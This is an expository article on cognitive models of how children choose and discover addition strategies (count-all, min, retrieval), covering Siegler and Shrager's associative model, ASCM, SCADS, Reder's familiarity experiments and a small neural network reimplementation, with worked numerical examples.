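# Explaining a repertoire of strategies by the learning that produces it, from models of human arithmetic to neural networks

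## What it means to generate a repertoire of strategies instead of listing it

In cognitive psychology, a strategy is a method a person uses to solve a problem when other methods would also have worked. Someone adding 3 and 6 may count out the answer on their fingers, count up from 6, or remember that the answer is 9. People usually have several such methods for arithmetic and switch among them, sometimes even when they see the same problem again. A person's repertoire is the set of strategies they have, together with how often they use each one and on which problems.

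Psychologists can explain a repertoire by listing its strategies. Since the 1980s they have also tried to generate repertoires with computer programs. Each program contains rules for learning, remembering and choosing, which are its generating mechanism. Psychologists give the program problems to practise on and see whether the mixture of strategies that emerges resembles a child's. Much of this work concerns simple addition, where the strategies are short enough to write out in full.

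### Three ways to add 3 and 6

The psychologists Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins define a strategy as a procedure that a person uses to reach a goal when other procedures could also reach it. Ostad (1997), in *Strategic Competence*, explains the definition with the example of a driver who shifts from first gear to second. Only one procedure will achieve the driver's goal, so that procedure is not a strategy. A pupil looking at 4 + 3 can choose from several procedures, so whichever one the pupil uses is a strategy. By this definition, retrieval, which means recalling a stored answer, is also a strategy if the person could have reached the answer in another way. Siegler and Jenkins call every strategy other than retrieval a backup strategy.

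Other researchers use "strategy" more broadly, to include how a person chooses a procedure. The narrower definition, which covers only the procedure itself, is more useful for comparing models, because a program can contain a good account of how children count without explaining why they chose to count.

The count-all strategy takes the most work of the common ones. A child using it on 3 + 6 puts up three fingers while counting "1, 2, 3", puts up six more while counting from 1 to 6, and then counts all nine. A child who can keep a running total in mind needs only the nine counts. With the min strategy, the child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller, thinking "6, 7, 8, 9", which takes three counts. The name comes from "minimum", because the smaller number determines how many counts are needed. With retrieval, the child recalls the 9 from memory without counting.

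In 1972 the psychologists Groen and Parkman used these differences to infer children's strategies from their response times. If every count takes about the same time, a child who uses the min strategy should take as long on 4 + 3 as on 3 + 6, since both require three counts. A child who counts everything out should be quicker on 4 + 3, which requires seven counts rather than nine. The first graders' times followed the smaller number more closely than anything else, and Groen and Parkman concluded that children of that age consistently use min. The same kind of analysis suggested that adults retrieve about 95% of their answers and count for the rest.

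### Children mix their strategies

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) said this account of young children was wrong, based on a study he had published the year before. He had timed children's additions, as others had, but had also collected their reports of how they solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in the earlier work. But the children described five approaches between them, most described at least three, and they reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

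Young children might not describe their own thinking accurately, so Siegler sorted the solution times by the strategy each child had reported. On trials where a child reported using min, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in any of the earlier studies. On trials where a child reported something else, it always explained less than 40%. The reports could hardly have separated the times so well if they bore no relation to what the children did. They are still fallible. In a later study by Siegler and Jenkins, some children said that they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Even so, Siegler's results show that an average over several strategies can mislead researchers by looking like the product of a single strategy.

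A single child also mixes strategies: the same first grader, given the same problem, will sometimes count from one, sometimes count from the larger number, and sometimes retrieve the answer. *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education* (Siegler, 2003) contrasts this with an older picture of development as a staircase, in which children move through the three strategies in that order and reach retrieval by third or fourth grade. Children, and adults too, keep using slower and less accurate strategies for years after mastering better ones. Schools do not encourage this variety. Most of the teachers in one set of interviews thought it was bad, and pupils whose teachers had told them to stop counting on their fingers kept doing it in their laps or behind their backs.

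### A list and a mechanism

Siegler's findings could be written as a list of five strategies, each with a percentage, perhaps broken down by problem and by age. Such a list is an advance on the min model, and it is necessary because, as Siegler points out, a model of how children change can be no better than its description of the states they pass through. A modeller working from the accepted facts of 1980, for example, would have tried to build a model in which first graders always use min.

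A list of strategies doesn't explain why children use them as they do. Kindergarteners and first graders, for example, use the min strategy considerably more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, and count from one more often on 5 + 5. A list can only record these preferences, but Siegler's computer simulation of children's addition produced them by learning how fast and how accurate each strategy was on each problem. On 9 + 1, min takes one count and counting from one takes ten. On 5 + 5, min takes five counts and counting from one again takes ten. Young children take longer over each count and make more mistakes when they count up from an arbitrary number than when they count from one, and Siegler built that difficulty into the program. With practice, the program came to favour min on 9 + 1. On 5 + 5 it favoured counting from one for a while, because halving the number of counts did not make up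 for the harder counting. Eventually retrieval took over on 5 + 5 too, once the program had linked the problem firmly enough with 10.

The program had no line specifying a preference about 5 + 5, but the preference depends on the extra difficulty that Siegler wrote in. He notes that if only the number of counts mattered, children would be expected to use min on every problem from the day they learned it. A model's result is informative to the extent that it differs from what was put in, and here the input was a fact about counting that other researchers had observed independently.

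A mechanism may also have consequences that nobody was trying to reproduce. The more accurately Siegler's program counted, the sooner it stopped counting, because each correct answer strengthened the memory that later made counting unnecessary. Children who carry out their backup strategies accurately also tend to retrieve correct answers more often. Other traits of capable children could explain this correlation, but nobody would have had a reason to look for it from a table of percentages.

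### What the mechanisms are made of

Siegler's program stores its knowledge of a problem as associative strengths, which are numbers for how strongly the problem is linked to each possible answer, right or wrong. A child may link 5 + 3 with 8 but also, more weakly, with 6, 7 and 9. In Siegler's illustration, the answer 3 has 0.80 of the total strength of 1.00 for the problem 2 + 1, so recall produces 3 on 80% of attempts. For 3 + 5, several answers share the strength and none stands out, so recall is unreliable.

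Other models use the vocabulary of ACT-R, psychologist John Anderson's general theory of human thinking, which is also a program researchers can use to build models of particular tasks. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, divides knowledge into facts and skills. A chunk is one stored fact, such as 3 + 4 = 7. Skills consist of production rules, if-then rules that act when their condition matches the current situation. The min strategy might include the rule "if the goal is to count up from the larger number, and the smaller number is not yet used up, then go to the next number." Each rule does very little, and a skill requires a great many of them. Anderson estimates that one kind of computer programming requires about 500.

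A mind with thousands of chunks needs a way to retrieve the right one. In ACT-R, each chunk has an activation, which determines how likely a person is to retrieve it and how quickly. Activation combines how useful the chunk has been in the past with how well it suits the present context, so seeing 3 + 6 raises the activation of the chunk 3 + 6 = 9. Anderson includes both because the world itself has this structure. In one count of *New York Times* headlines that he cites, the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on a given day, but a 75% chance on days when "virus" also appeared. Because activation depends on context, it shifts from moment to moment with whatever a person is attending to, whereas an associative strength in Siegler's program changes only as the program learns.

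### Supplied and derived

Models made of such parts can match human behaviour closely, down to the time that people spend on each symbol of an equation. Anderson remarks that this success makes it more pressing to explain how the rules and facts got into the mind and why the appropriate ones usually come up. A program that adds like a seven-year-old because its author typed in what seven-year-olds do is still a list of strategies, even though it can carry them out.

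For any model, it therefore helps to separate what is supplied, meaning whatever the modeller writes into the program, from what is derived, meaning whatever appears only when the program runs. For a repertoire of strategies, there are four things to ask about.

| | Supplied | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| The strategies themselves | The modeller writes in count-all, min or retrieval as a finished procedure | The procedure takes shape from smaller parts as the model learns |
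| The choice among them | The modeller fixes which strategy goes with which problem, or how often | The choice follows from the model's stored answers and its record of past results |
| The change in their use over time | The modeller sets a different mixture for each age | The mixture shifts because the model learns from the problems it solves |
| The invention of new ones | The modeller adds min at a chosen moment | A model that starts with count-all arrives at min on its own |

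Siegler's 1988 simulation derived the choice among strategies and the change over time, as the case of 5 + 5 shows, but the strategies themselves (counting from one, min and retrieval) were in the program from the start. The simulation did not invent new ones, and Siegler called their acquisition perhaps the "most conspicuous gap" in the account. When he and Jenkins gave addition problems to nine four- and five-year-olds who had shown no sign of knowing the min strategy, seven of them discovered it within about thirty sessions. Problems such as 24 + 3, which are laborious to count out from one, helped a good deal. But difficulty cannot be the whole cause, because Siegler later reported that children also discover new strategies while their old ones are working well. A program that searched for a new method only after a failure would miss those discoveries.

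The line between what a modeller supplies and what a program derives is less clear than a table makes it look, mainly because of the practice problems. Herbert Simon described an ant whose path across a beach is complicated only because the beach is. Anderson applies this image to learning and argues that simple learning processes in a complicated environment are enough to produce complicated knowledge. If Anderson is right, a modeller who decides which sums a program will practise, and how often, supplies a good part of its eventual repertoire without writing any strategies.

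Researchers in interpretability, who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, face the same choice between a list and a mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the arithmetic of several language models to a "bag of heuristics", many small units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) catalogued such units across equations, word problems and computer code. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that most work of this kind describes what a finished network computes without explaining why training produced those computations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes much the same point.

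## Recall first, count if unsure: the Siegler and Shrager model

Siegler's 1988 simulation grew out of a simpler program that he and Jeff Shrager published four years earlier in a chapter called "Strategy Choices in Addition and Subtraction". The earlier program tries to recall an answer, and counts if it cannot recall one with enough confidence. It keeps no record of how well each strategy has worked. Psychologists call it the distribution-of-associations model, because what the program does with a problem depends on how associative strength is spread over the possible answers. One table of numbers and one learning rule are enough to produce a mixture of recall and counting, without any part of the program comparing the two.

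### How the program answers a problem

The program's memory is in effect a table of associative strengths, with a row for each problem and a column for each possible answer. Siegler calls a row peaked if one answer has most of the strength, as for 2 + 1, and flat if no answer stands out, as for 3 + 5.

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, summarise how the 1984 program uses this table. Given a problem, it goes through these steps:

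1. It sets two numbers. The confidence criterion is the associative strength that an answer must exceed before the program will state it. The search length is the number of times the program may try to recall an answer before giving up.
2. It draws an answer at random from the problem's row. The chance of drawing a given answer is that answer's strength divided by the total strength in the row.
3. If the strength of that answer exceeds the confidence criterion, the program states it. If not, the program draws again, until it has used up its attempts.
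4. If every attempt fails, the program turns to its backup strategy. It represents both numbers, as a child does by putting up fingers, and counts them.
5. It strengthens the link between the problem and whichever answer it has stated.

The program uses counting more often for hard problems without measuring how hard they are. It does so only because their rows are flat, so recall tends to fail.

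### A worked example

In the row for 2 + 1, the answer 3 holds 0.80 of the strength. If the confidence criterion is 0.50, only 3 can pass, so each attempt at recall succeeds with probability 0.80. If the program may try twice, both attempts fail with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so it recalls the answer with probability 0.96 and counts the other 4% of the time. In general, if the answers that can pass hold a share *p* of the strength and the program may try *n* times, it recalls an answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A third attempt would raise the probability of recall for 2 + 1 to 0.992.

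For 3 + 5, suppose that the answer 8 has a strength of 0.30, and that 7, 9, 6 and 5 have 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With the same criterion of 0.50, no answer can pass. The program will always count, however many attempts it makes. Other criteria give quite different behaviour from the same row:

| Problem | Confidence criterion | Answers that can pass | Recalls within two attempts | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
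| 2 + 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 3 + 5 | 0.50 | none | 0% | 100% |
| 3 + 5 | 0.28 | 8 | 51% | 49% |
| 3 + 5 | 0.05 | all five | 100%, but 70% of the answers are wrong | 0% |

With a criterion of 0.28, the program recalls 8 about half the time and counts the other half. First graders also solve the same problem in different ways on different occasions, and the program reproduces this without a rule for varying its strategy. With a criterion of 0.05, it states the first answer it draws, which amounts to guessing. Two children could have identical memories and still have different repertoires, because one requires more confidence before answering from memory.

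### Learning from its own answers

Each time the program answers a problem, it strengthens that answer in the table, whether the answer is right or wrong and whether it came from recall or counting, as Uittenhove and her co-authors explain. Right answers gain more, by a ratio of two to one according to Davies (1999), who summarises a dissertation on arithmetic by the psychologist Christian Lebiere. This difference assumes a source of feedback, such as a parent or teacher, on which answers are right.

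Counting errors have lasting effects under this rule. Suppose a child starts with no associations, counts on every problem at first, and states a recalled answer only when its strength exceeds 35 units. A right answer adds two units and a wrong one adds one. The child counts out 2 + 1 correctly nine times in ten, but 3 + 5 only six times in ten, because it takes eight counts and so gives more chances to slip.

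After 20 tries at 2 + 1, the child has been right 18 times and wrong twice. The answer 3 has 36 units, enough to pass, and the wrong answers have 2 in total. An attempt at recall now produces 3 about 95% of the time. On 3 + 5, the child needs 30 tries to be right 18 times, making 12 mistakes along the way. The answer 8 also has 36 units, but the wrong answers have 12, so an attempt at recall produces 8 only 75% of the time. Poor counting has delayed recall by ten tries and made it less reliable. The delay would be longer in practice, because preschoolers meet small sums more often than large ones.

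The same arithmetic explains why accurate counters stop counting sooner. Once recall starts to succeed, each correct recall adds two more units to the correct answer, which is already the strongest. Counting then becomes rarer without any rule that reduces it, because the program counts only after recall has failed, and recall fails less and less often.

If early counting shapes later recall, children's recall errors should resemble their earlier calculation errors. Siegler found this in multiplication, where the usual backup strategy is repeated addition. A child working out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or may make an addition error and get 33. Children make the same kinds of mistake when they retrieve answers, and so do adults under time pressure. Third and fourth graders were also more likely to retrieve correct answers to problems they could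 solve by repeated addition. The similar errors are good evidence for the learning rule, because a general difference in difficulty between problems would not by itself explain why 28 and 36 are such common wrong answers to 8 × 4.

A learner can recover from a bad start even though the learning rule strengthens mistakes as well as correct answers. Siegler illustrates this with his simulation of multiplication, which gave a wrong answer on 8 of its first 10 attempts at 8 × 9. Under the two-to-one rule, a wrong answer overtakes the right one only if the learner states that wrong answer more than twice as often. This is less likely because mistakes are usually spread over several answers. Heavy use of backup strategies early on also helps, because the learner keeps working out answers afresh while memory is still unreliable. A learner with a very low confidence criterion is more likely to get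 trapped in mistakes, because it states weak wrong answers from memory and strengthens them each time.

### How well the program matches children

The model implies that children should count most on the problems that produce the most errors, because a flat row makes a recalled answer both less likely to pass the criterion and more likely to be wrong. Four- and five-year-olds show this pattern. Macmillan's *Young children’s strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook figure based on data that Siegler published in 1986, shows a strong correlation between the percentage of errors on each problem and how often children visibly used a strategy such as counting on their fingers. The children usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2, which they found easy, and usually counted on 4 + 3, which they found hard.

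With practice, Siegler and Shrager's program moved towards retrieval, soonest on the smallest problems. Siegler (1988) reports that the later version used retrieval most when both numbers were small and counted from one mainly when both were large. It also had difficulty with the same problems as children and made the same errors on them. But he describes the match only as "much like" children's behaviour and gives no measure of how close it was. The evidence shows that the simulations put problems in roughly the right order. It is weaker on whether they predict how often children will count on a given problem, for example on 60% of trials rather than 40%.

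Siegler and Shrager gave the program much of what it needed to get that order right: the counting procedure, its tendency to go wrong on larger sums, and how often each problem came up. The program used these to derive which problems it would recall, which it would count, and how the balance would change. The derivation is informative, but a different mechanism given the same inputs might well have put the problems in a similar order. In particular, the fact that children count on hard problems does not show that they first tried to remember the answer.

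### Deciding before remembering

The psychologist Lynne Reder and her colleagues argue that people often decide whether to recall or calculate before trying to recall anything, and that they base this decision on how familiar the problem looks. Someone who has often seen 27 × 34 will expect to remember the answer, whether or not they do.

*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the experiment by Reder and Frank Ritter that began the dispute. Adults saw two-digit additions and multiplications and had 850 milliseconds to say whether they would retrieve the answer or compute it. Reder and Ritter meant this to be too short a time to retrieve the answer first. Those who chose to retrieve then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering, while those who chose to compute had 20 seconds. People could usually retrieve the answer when they said they would. But some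 problems showed a familiar pair of numbers with the operation switched between addition and multiplication. Participants did not know the answers to these, yet they chose to retrieve just as often as on the problems they had practised.

A defender of the 1984 model could reply that people may have mistaken the trick problem for the original and glimpsed the original's answer early. They would then have been trying to recall first, as the model requires, but have recalled the wrong answer. Schunn and colleagues call this the early-read hypothesis and acknowledge some evidence for it from another laboratory, where showing people an answer in advance had sometimes increased their feeling that they knew it.

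To test the reply, Schunn and colleagues needed problems that became familiar without participants learning their answers. They gave 25 students and graduates a mix of two-digit multiplications and problems with an invented operation, "sharp". To work out 52 # 34, for example, a participant adds the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8), adds the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplies the two sums and then multiplies by 3 to get 144, and keeps the last two digits, 44. A fast, correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation only 5, so that people had a reason to risk retrieving.

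For four of each participant's sixteen problems, the screen went blank on about five of every seven appearances, as soon as the participant had chosen between retrieving and computing. The participant therefore saw the problem again without working out an answer or being shown one. Each interrupted appearance should have made the participant more inclined to choose retrieval if familiarity with the problem guides the choice, but should have made no difference if an early glimpse of some answer guides it.

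The results from the 20 participants with usable data favoured familiarity. The more often people had judged a problem, the more often they chose to retrieve, even after allowing for how many times they had tried to answer it. After controlling for the total time people had spent looking at each problem, the special and ordinary problems no longer differed in how often people chose to retrieve. Yet participants knew the answers to only about 10% of the special problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones. The interrupted appearances had not strengthened the answers either, because they did not speed up people's responses when they did answer.

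Siegler had also suggested that familiarity might guide the choice only when people had seen the problem a short time before. But in a second experiment, Schunn and colleagues found that familiarity still affected people's decisions 24 hours later. Metcalfe's doctoral thesis (2010) reports a related effect with much simpler sums. People who had practised problems such as three + four and six + nine were more likely to report retrieving the answer to four + six, a problem they had not practised but which used numbers from those they had.

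Schunn and colleagues also built a competing model, a network that links the numbers in a problem to a node for the whole problem, and that node to the answer. Each node has a long-term strength, *B* = *c* Σ *tᵢ*⁻ᵈ, where *tᵢ* is the time since the *i*-th encounter and *c* and *d* are constants. Each encounter adds to the strength, but its contribution fades, quickly at first and then slowly, so some familiarity remains the next day. The model chooses between retrieving and computing by how active the problem's node is. Activation reaches that node before the answer, so the model can choose without completing a retrieval. With the same settings, the model fitted both Reder and Ritter's results and the new ones.

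These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that people always try to recall first, but weaker evidence against the model's account of how a repertoire develops. The participants were adults who had to choose within a second, with a large reward for choosing to retrieve. A four-year-old with no deadline may simply try to remember. Reder had some evidence that people choose a strategy even when they are not asked to. In her earlier work on answering questions, people who simply answered took as long as the total time others took to announce a strategy and then answer. But that work did not concern young children's sums either.

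In ordinary practice, familiarity and associative strength grow together. A child who has solved 2 + 1 many times has both seen the problem often and linked it firmly with 3. Either mechanism will then lead to recall for 2 + 1 and counting for 3 + 5, so a match with children's everyday repertoires could not show which one they use. Separating the two required an artificial procedure in which people saw problems repeatedly without solving them. Siegler's later version of the model selects a strategy before attempting recall, but it bases that selection on past results rather than familiarity.

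### Rebuilding the model as a neural network

Four decades after the original chapter, Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, replaced the table of associative strengths with a small artificial neural network, borrowing several components from large language models. The network handles the numbers 1 to 5 and two tasks, counting up and adding. It turns each number into a list of adjustable values, called an embedding, and a gate adjusts the weight each number receives according to the task. The output is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, which serves the same function as a row in the old table.

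In the 1984 table, strengthening the link between 2 + 3 and 5 does not change the row for 2 + 4. The network uses the same adjustable values for all problems, so practice on one can help or harm the others, and counting can interfere with addition.

Rahman and Shrager also changed how the program measures confidence. The original tested the strength of a single answer. The new model uses the entropy of the whole set of probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how widely they spread. The entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1.1 for a set with 0.80 on one answer and 0.05 on each of four others, and about 2.2 for the flat row for 3 + 5 in the worked example. Low entropy means high confidence, even if the most probable answer is wrong. Like the original, the new model bases confidence on the possible answers rather than the familiarity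 of the problem, so Reder's objection applies to it too.

When the network's confidence in a sum is too low, the program counts on its fingers. It uses the network's own ability to count up, feeding each output back in as the next input. If the network has not yet learned that 4 follows 3, the finger-counting will go wrong too. The program then trains the network on the answer it reached. When the network's confidence in counting itself is low, the program gives it the right answer, as a parent might. The program also keeps a confidence value for each strategy, which it updates after every problem and uses in later choices.

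Rahman and Shrager trained the network on counting from the start of each run and introduced addition at different times. Easier problems came up more often early on, and harder ones later. The network learned addition in similar stages each time. At first, finger-counting became more common while accuracy stayed level. Accuracy then rose quickly, levelled off again, and climbed gradually until it was nearly perfect, as finger-counting declined to zero with several smaller peaks on the way. When addition was introduced too early, the network could not yet count well enough for finger-counting to help much, so it did worse at first but soon caught up with further training. Rahman and Shrager suggest that language models might also benefit from learning basic number skills before harder reasoning, but they did not test this on a language model.

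Early in training on the problem 3 + 4, the network assigned some probability to 3 and 4, the numbers in the question, and some to 5, which comes next in the sequence 3, 4, 5. It also assigned some to 6, 8 and 9, which are the results of miscounting. Over 50,000 training steps, the probabilities of these wrong answers fell until 7 had nearly all the probability.

Siegler and Shrager biased the 1984 program's starting associations to reflect the counting experience that a preschooler would already have. In the new network, the bias towards 5 on 3 + 4 comes from the counting practice itself. The rise and fall of finger-counting also results from training and the confidence threshold, without a schedule for when to stop. Rahman and Shrager compare these curves with the earlier theory's predictions, not with measurements of children. They therefore show that a network can reproduce the theory's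 pattern, but not how closely it would match children in a classroom.

Rahman and Shrager still supply the finger-counting routine. The network learns which number follows which, but they wrote the procedure that combines those steps into a sum and decided that the program would use it when unsure. As in 1984, the program has only recall and finger-counting for addition, and practice changes only how often it uses each. They plan to add more strategies that suit different sums, and eventually to have the model discover strategies itself.

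## From choosing strategies to discovering them: ASCM and SCADS

The 1984 program counts only when recall fails, and it has only one way of counting. Children have several, so a fuller model needs a way to choose among them. Siegler sketched such a model in 1988, and he and Shipley published a more developed version, the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model (ASCM), in 1995. In 1998, Shrager and Siegler extended ASCM into the Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation (SCADS), which begins without the min strategy and starts using it after practice.

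### Strategies with track records

ASCM keeps the older program's table of answers and also records, each time it uses a strategy, how long the strategy took and whether the answer was right. In the 1988 version, Siegler used these records to give each strategy a strength with two parts. The local value reflects how well the strategy has done on the current problem, and the global value reflects how well it has done on all problems. On a problem new to the program, only the global value counts. The 1995 version also tracks how each strategy does on problems that share particular features (Siegler, 2006, *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*).

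The program chooses each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. If counting from one has a strength of 6 on some problem, min 3 and retrieval 1, the program counts from one 60% of the time, uses min 30% and tries retrieval 10%. When it tries retrieval and no answer passes the confidence criterion, it chooses again among all three. Because it chooses by share, the program keeps using the weaker strategies for a long time, as children do with their slower methods. If it always chose the strongest strategy, it would drop the other two at once.

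Under this rule, a new strategy has no strength because it has no record, so the program would never choose it and it would never acquire a record. Siegler therefore gave each new strategy "novelty points", which temporarily add to its strength. Suppose counting from one has a strength of 6, retrieval has 2, and min is new and has 0. Two novelty points give min a 20% chance of being chosen. The points decrease as the program gathers results, and once they are gone, min's strength depends only on its speed and accuracy. Siegler justified the points partly on psychological grounds, citing Piaget's view that people like to exercise abilities they have just developed, but they also solve a problem created by the choice rule.

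### Why counting from one survives on 5 + 5

First graders prefer min on 9 + 1 and counting from one on 5 + 5. Both preferences follow from these records if counting on from an arbitrary number is harder than counting from one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child counting from one takes one second per count and slips on 2% of counts. When counting on from a larger number, the child takes 2.5 seconds per count and slips on 5%.

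| Problem | Strategy | Counts | Time | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | Min | 1 | 2.5 seconds | 95% |
| 9 + 1 | Counting from one | 10 | 10 seconds | 82% |
| 5 + 5 | Min | 5 | 12.5 seconds | 77% |
| 5 + 5 | Counting from one | 10 | 10 seconds | 82% |

Min does much better on 9 + 1. On 5 + 5 it is slower and less accurate, because each of its counts is more than twice as hard.

More generally, if each count takes *k* times as long when counting on as when counting from one, min is faster whenever the smaller number is less than 1/*k* of the total. With *k* = 2.5, the limit is two fifths. The child should then prefer min on 3 + 6, where the smaller number is a third of the total, and counting from one on 4 + 3, where it is three sevenths. Siegler's simulation used min most when the smaller number was very small and the two numbers were far apart, and he had found the same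 pattern in children from kindergarten to second grade. The smaller number is never more than half the total, so min would be faster on every problem if *k* fell below 2.

### Watching children discover min

ASCM can adopt a new strategy but cannot produce one. In 1988 Siegler expected difficulty to be an important cause of discovery. He wrote that children are especially likely to create strategies when their existing ones prove inadequate, and he hoped to borrow a mechanism from programs such as Allen Newell's Soar and Kurt VanLehn's Sierra. Both learn from impasses, which are points where a program has a goal but knows no step that would achieve it.

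Siegler and Jenkins were by then collecting the data that would test this idea. Over roughly thirty sessions with four- and five-year-olds, they videotaped the children and asked them after each problem how they had solved it. The children heard whether each answer was right and got a gold star if it was. Because the researchers had a record of every trial, they could look for the one on which a child first used min.

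The figure of seven discoverers among nine children comes from the 1988 interim report. Jones and VanLehn (1991) report in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* that the finished 1989 study had seven among eight. As far as Siegler and Jenkins could tell, the children's schools were teaching them only count-all. Some of the seven discovered min within the first five sessions, others between the 25th and the 30th. All eight children also began to use the shortcut sum, a shorter form of count-all in which the child counts straight from one to the total without first counting each number separately.

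In the eighth week, Siegler and Jenkins introduced "challenge problems" such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which take only two or three counts with min. Within two sessions, children's use of min rose from 15% to 65% of counting trials. The gain lasted when ordinary problems such as 7 + 4 returned. The interim report concluded that the challenge problems encouraged children both to discover min and to use it. According to Jones and VanLehn, the finished study supports only the claim that the problems increased use of min among children who had already discovered it.

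Most first uses of min came on easy sums. Jones and VanLehn quote six of the problems: 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. They also write that no child first used min on a challenge problem, which seems inconsistent with 1 + 24. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, report that 71% of first uses were on small problems, 14.5% on larger ones and 14.5% on challenge problems. Those percentages fit five, one and one of the seven children, so one child probably did discover min on 1 + 24.

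The rest showed little sign of an impasse. They took longer than usual on the trial where they discovered min and on those just before it, but error rates did not suggest that the problems were especially hard, and some children had already solved the same problem by other means. Siegler and Jenkins suggested that impasses may drive changes that correct wrong answers, while other causes drive changes that only save effort.

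Grupe and Bray followed 27 kindergartners through two sessions a week for 12 weeks and found a larger role for hard problems. Half of the problems were small, a quarter were larger and a quarter were challenge problems. Children made equal numbers of min discoveries on each type, so discovery was twice as likely on a larger or challenge problem as on a small one. They also usually answered correctly on the trials where they discovered a strategy, so hard problems may make a better method more attractive even when the old one hasn't failed. Siegler and Jenkins could easily have missed such an effect because they introduced challenge problems only in the eighth week.

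Children who discovered min did not always adopt it. Some could explain the new method at once, and one called it a "smart answer", while others denied having used it. Children who seemed aware of the strategy later used it on about 60% of the trials where they counted, and the others used it on less than 10%. No child in the study adopted a counting method that would give wrong sums even when carried out correctly. A learner who varied the steps of count-all at random would find many such methods, so any model of discovery has to explain why the children adopted none of them.

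### How SCADS edits a strategy

In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) argued that no single kind of mechanism could produce both the variety in children's strategies and the limits on that variety. Associative mechanisms, like those in ASCM, strengthen whatever has worked, while metacognitive mechanisms operate on the learner's own procedures. SCADS combines the two by adding three metacognitive parts to ASCM.

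The "attentional spotlight" divides a limited supply of attention. A strategy that the program has not mastered takes most of it, which makes correct execution more likely. As the strategy becomes automatic with practice, it frees attention to search for improvements. The program therefore starts to innovate when its current method works reliably, which is consistent with children discovering min on sums they could already do.

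The program uses the free attention to run two "strategy-change heuristics" on a record of the steps it took on the previous problem. One looks for redundant steps and deletes a set of them. The other looks for a strategy that works better when its steps come in a certain order, and creates a version that always uses that order.

The heuristics can also produce nonsense, such as a procedure that counts the first number twice and ignores the second. A filter called the "goal sketch" therefore checks whether each proposed procedure represents both numbers and includes both in the total. If it doesn't, the program discards the proposal without trying it. A proposal that passes joins the other strategies, and ASCM's choice rule determines how often the program uses it.

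With these parts, a few small edits are enough to get from count-all to min. One possible route, for 3 + 6, is as follows:

| Strategy | What the child counts | Counts | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-all | 1 to 3, 1 to 6, then 1 to 9 | 18 | |
| Shortcut sum | 1 to 3, then on to 9 | 9 | Delete the repeated count |
| Shortcut sum, larger number first | 1 to 6, then on to 9 | 9 | Fix the order |
| Min | From 6, on to 9 | 3 | Delete the count up to 6 |

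Putting the larger number first doesn't reduce the number of counts, but it makes the task easier. A child counting from 4 to 9 has to track both the total and how many of the six counts have gone by, while a child counting from 7 to 9 has only three counts to track along with the total. Children make more errors with the shortcut sum when the second number is larger, and Siegler and Jenkins saw some children start to put the larger number first before they used min.

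HPM, a program Neches published in 1987, had already turned count-all into min by deleting redundant steps. To do this, it monitored a complete record of its own processing. Jones and VanLehn object that HPM makes unrealistic demands on memory and has to pass through two intermediate strategies that children hardly use. In one, the child counts on from whichever number comes first, so that 3 + 6 becomes "3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9". Only one child in the Siegler and Jenkins study did this, on six trials, all after discovering min. The other strategy never appeared. SCADS needs a record of only the last problem, and the route in the table avoids counting on from the first number.

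### Eight parallels with children

*SCADS*, the 1998 article in which Shrager and Siegler introduced the program, lists eight ways in which the program's behaviour resembles children's. They tested each one by comparing what the program does with what researchers have seen children do, especially in the Siegler and Jenkins study. The last column gives the part of the design that most plausibly explains the match.

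| Parallel | What children do | Likely source in SCADS |
|---|---|---|
| Uses diverse strategies for a long time | They never settle on one strategy for all problems | Choice in proportion to strength |
| Chooses adaptively | They use min most when the smaller number is very small | Records of speed and accuracy |
| Discovers the same strategies | All eight found the shortcut sum, and seven found min | The two heuristics and the goal sketch |
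| Discovers them in the same order | The shortcut sum generally comes before min | Each edit starts from a strategy already in use |
| Discovers without trial and error | They adopt no invalid counting method | The goal sketch |
| Discovers without having failed | Most first uses of min come on easy sums | Attention that practice sets free |
| Generalises new strategies narrowly | They used min on only 15% of counting trials before the challenge problems | Old strategies have longer records |
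| Generalises more broadly after challenging problems | Use of min rises to 65% | Min far outperforms counting from one on sums like 24 + 3 |

The eight parallels are not equally informative. The program has a filter against invalid strategies, so the absence of trial and error follows directly from its design. Discovery without failure is a little more informative. Shrager and Siegler arranged for free attention to trigger the search, but when attention becomes free depends on the program's practice. The jump after the challenge problems is the best evidence. It depends on records the program has built up and on a change in the problems, and neither the heuristics nor the filter contains a rule about large numbers.

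The comparisons are also more qualitative than quantitative. Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, report that SCADS changes strategies far more rapidly than children do. They had hoped to measure how well their own model fitted the children, but detailed raw data from the 1989 study were no longer available. The evidence for SCADS is therefore good on which strategies appear and in what order, but weaker on how quickly they spread.

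### From addition to a simple insight

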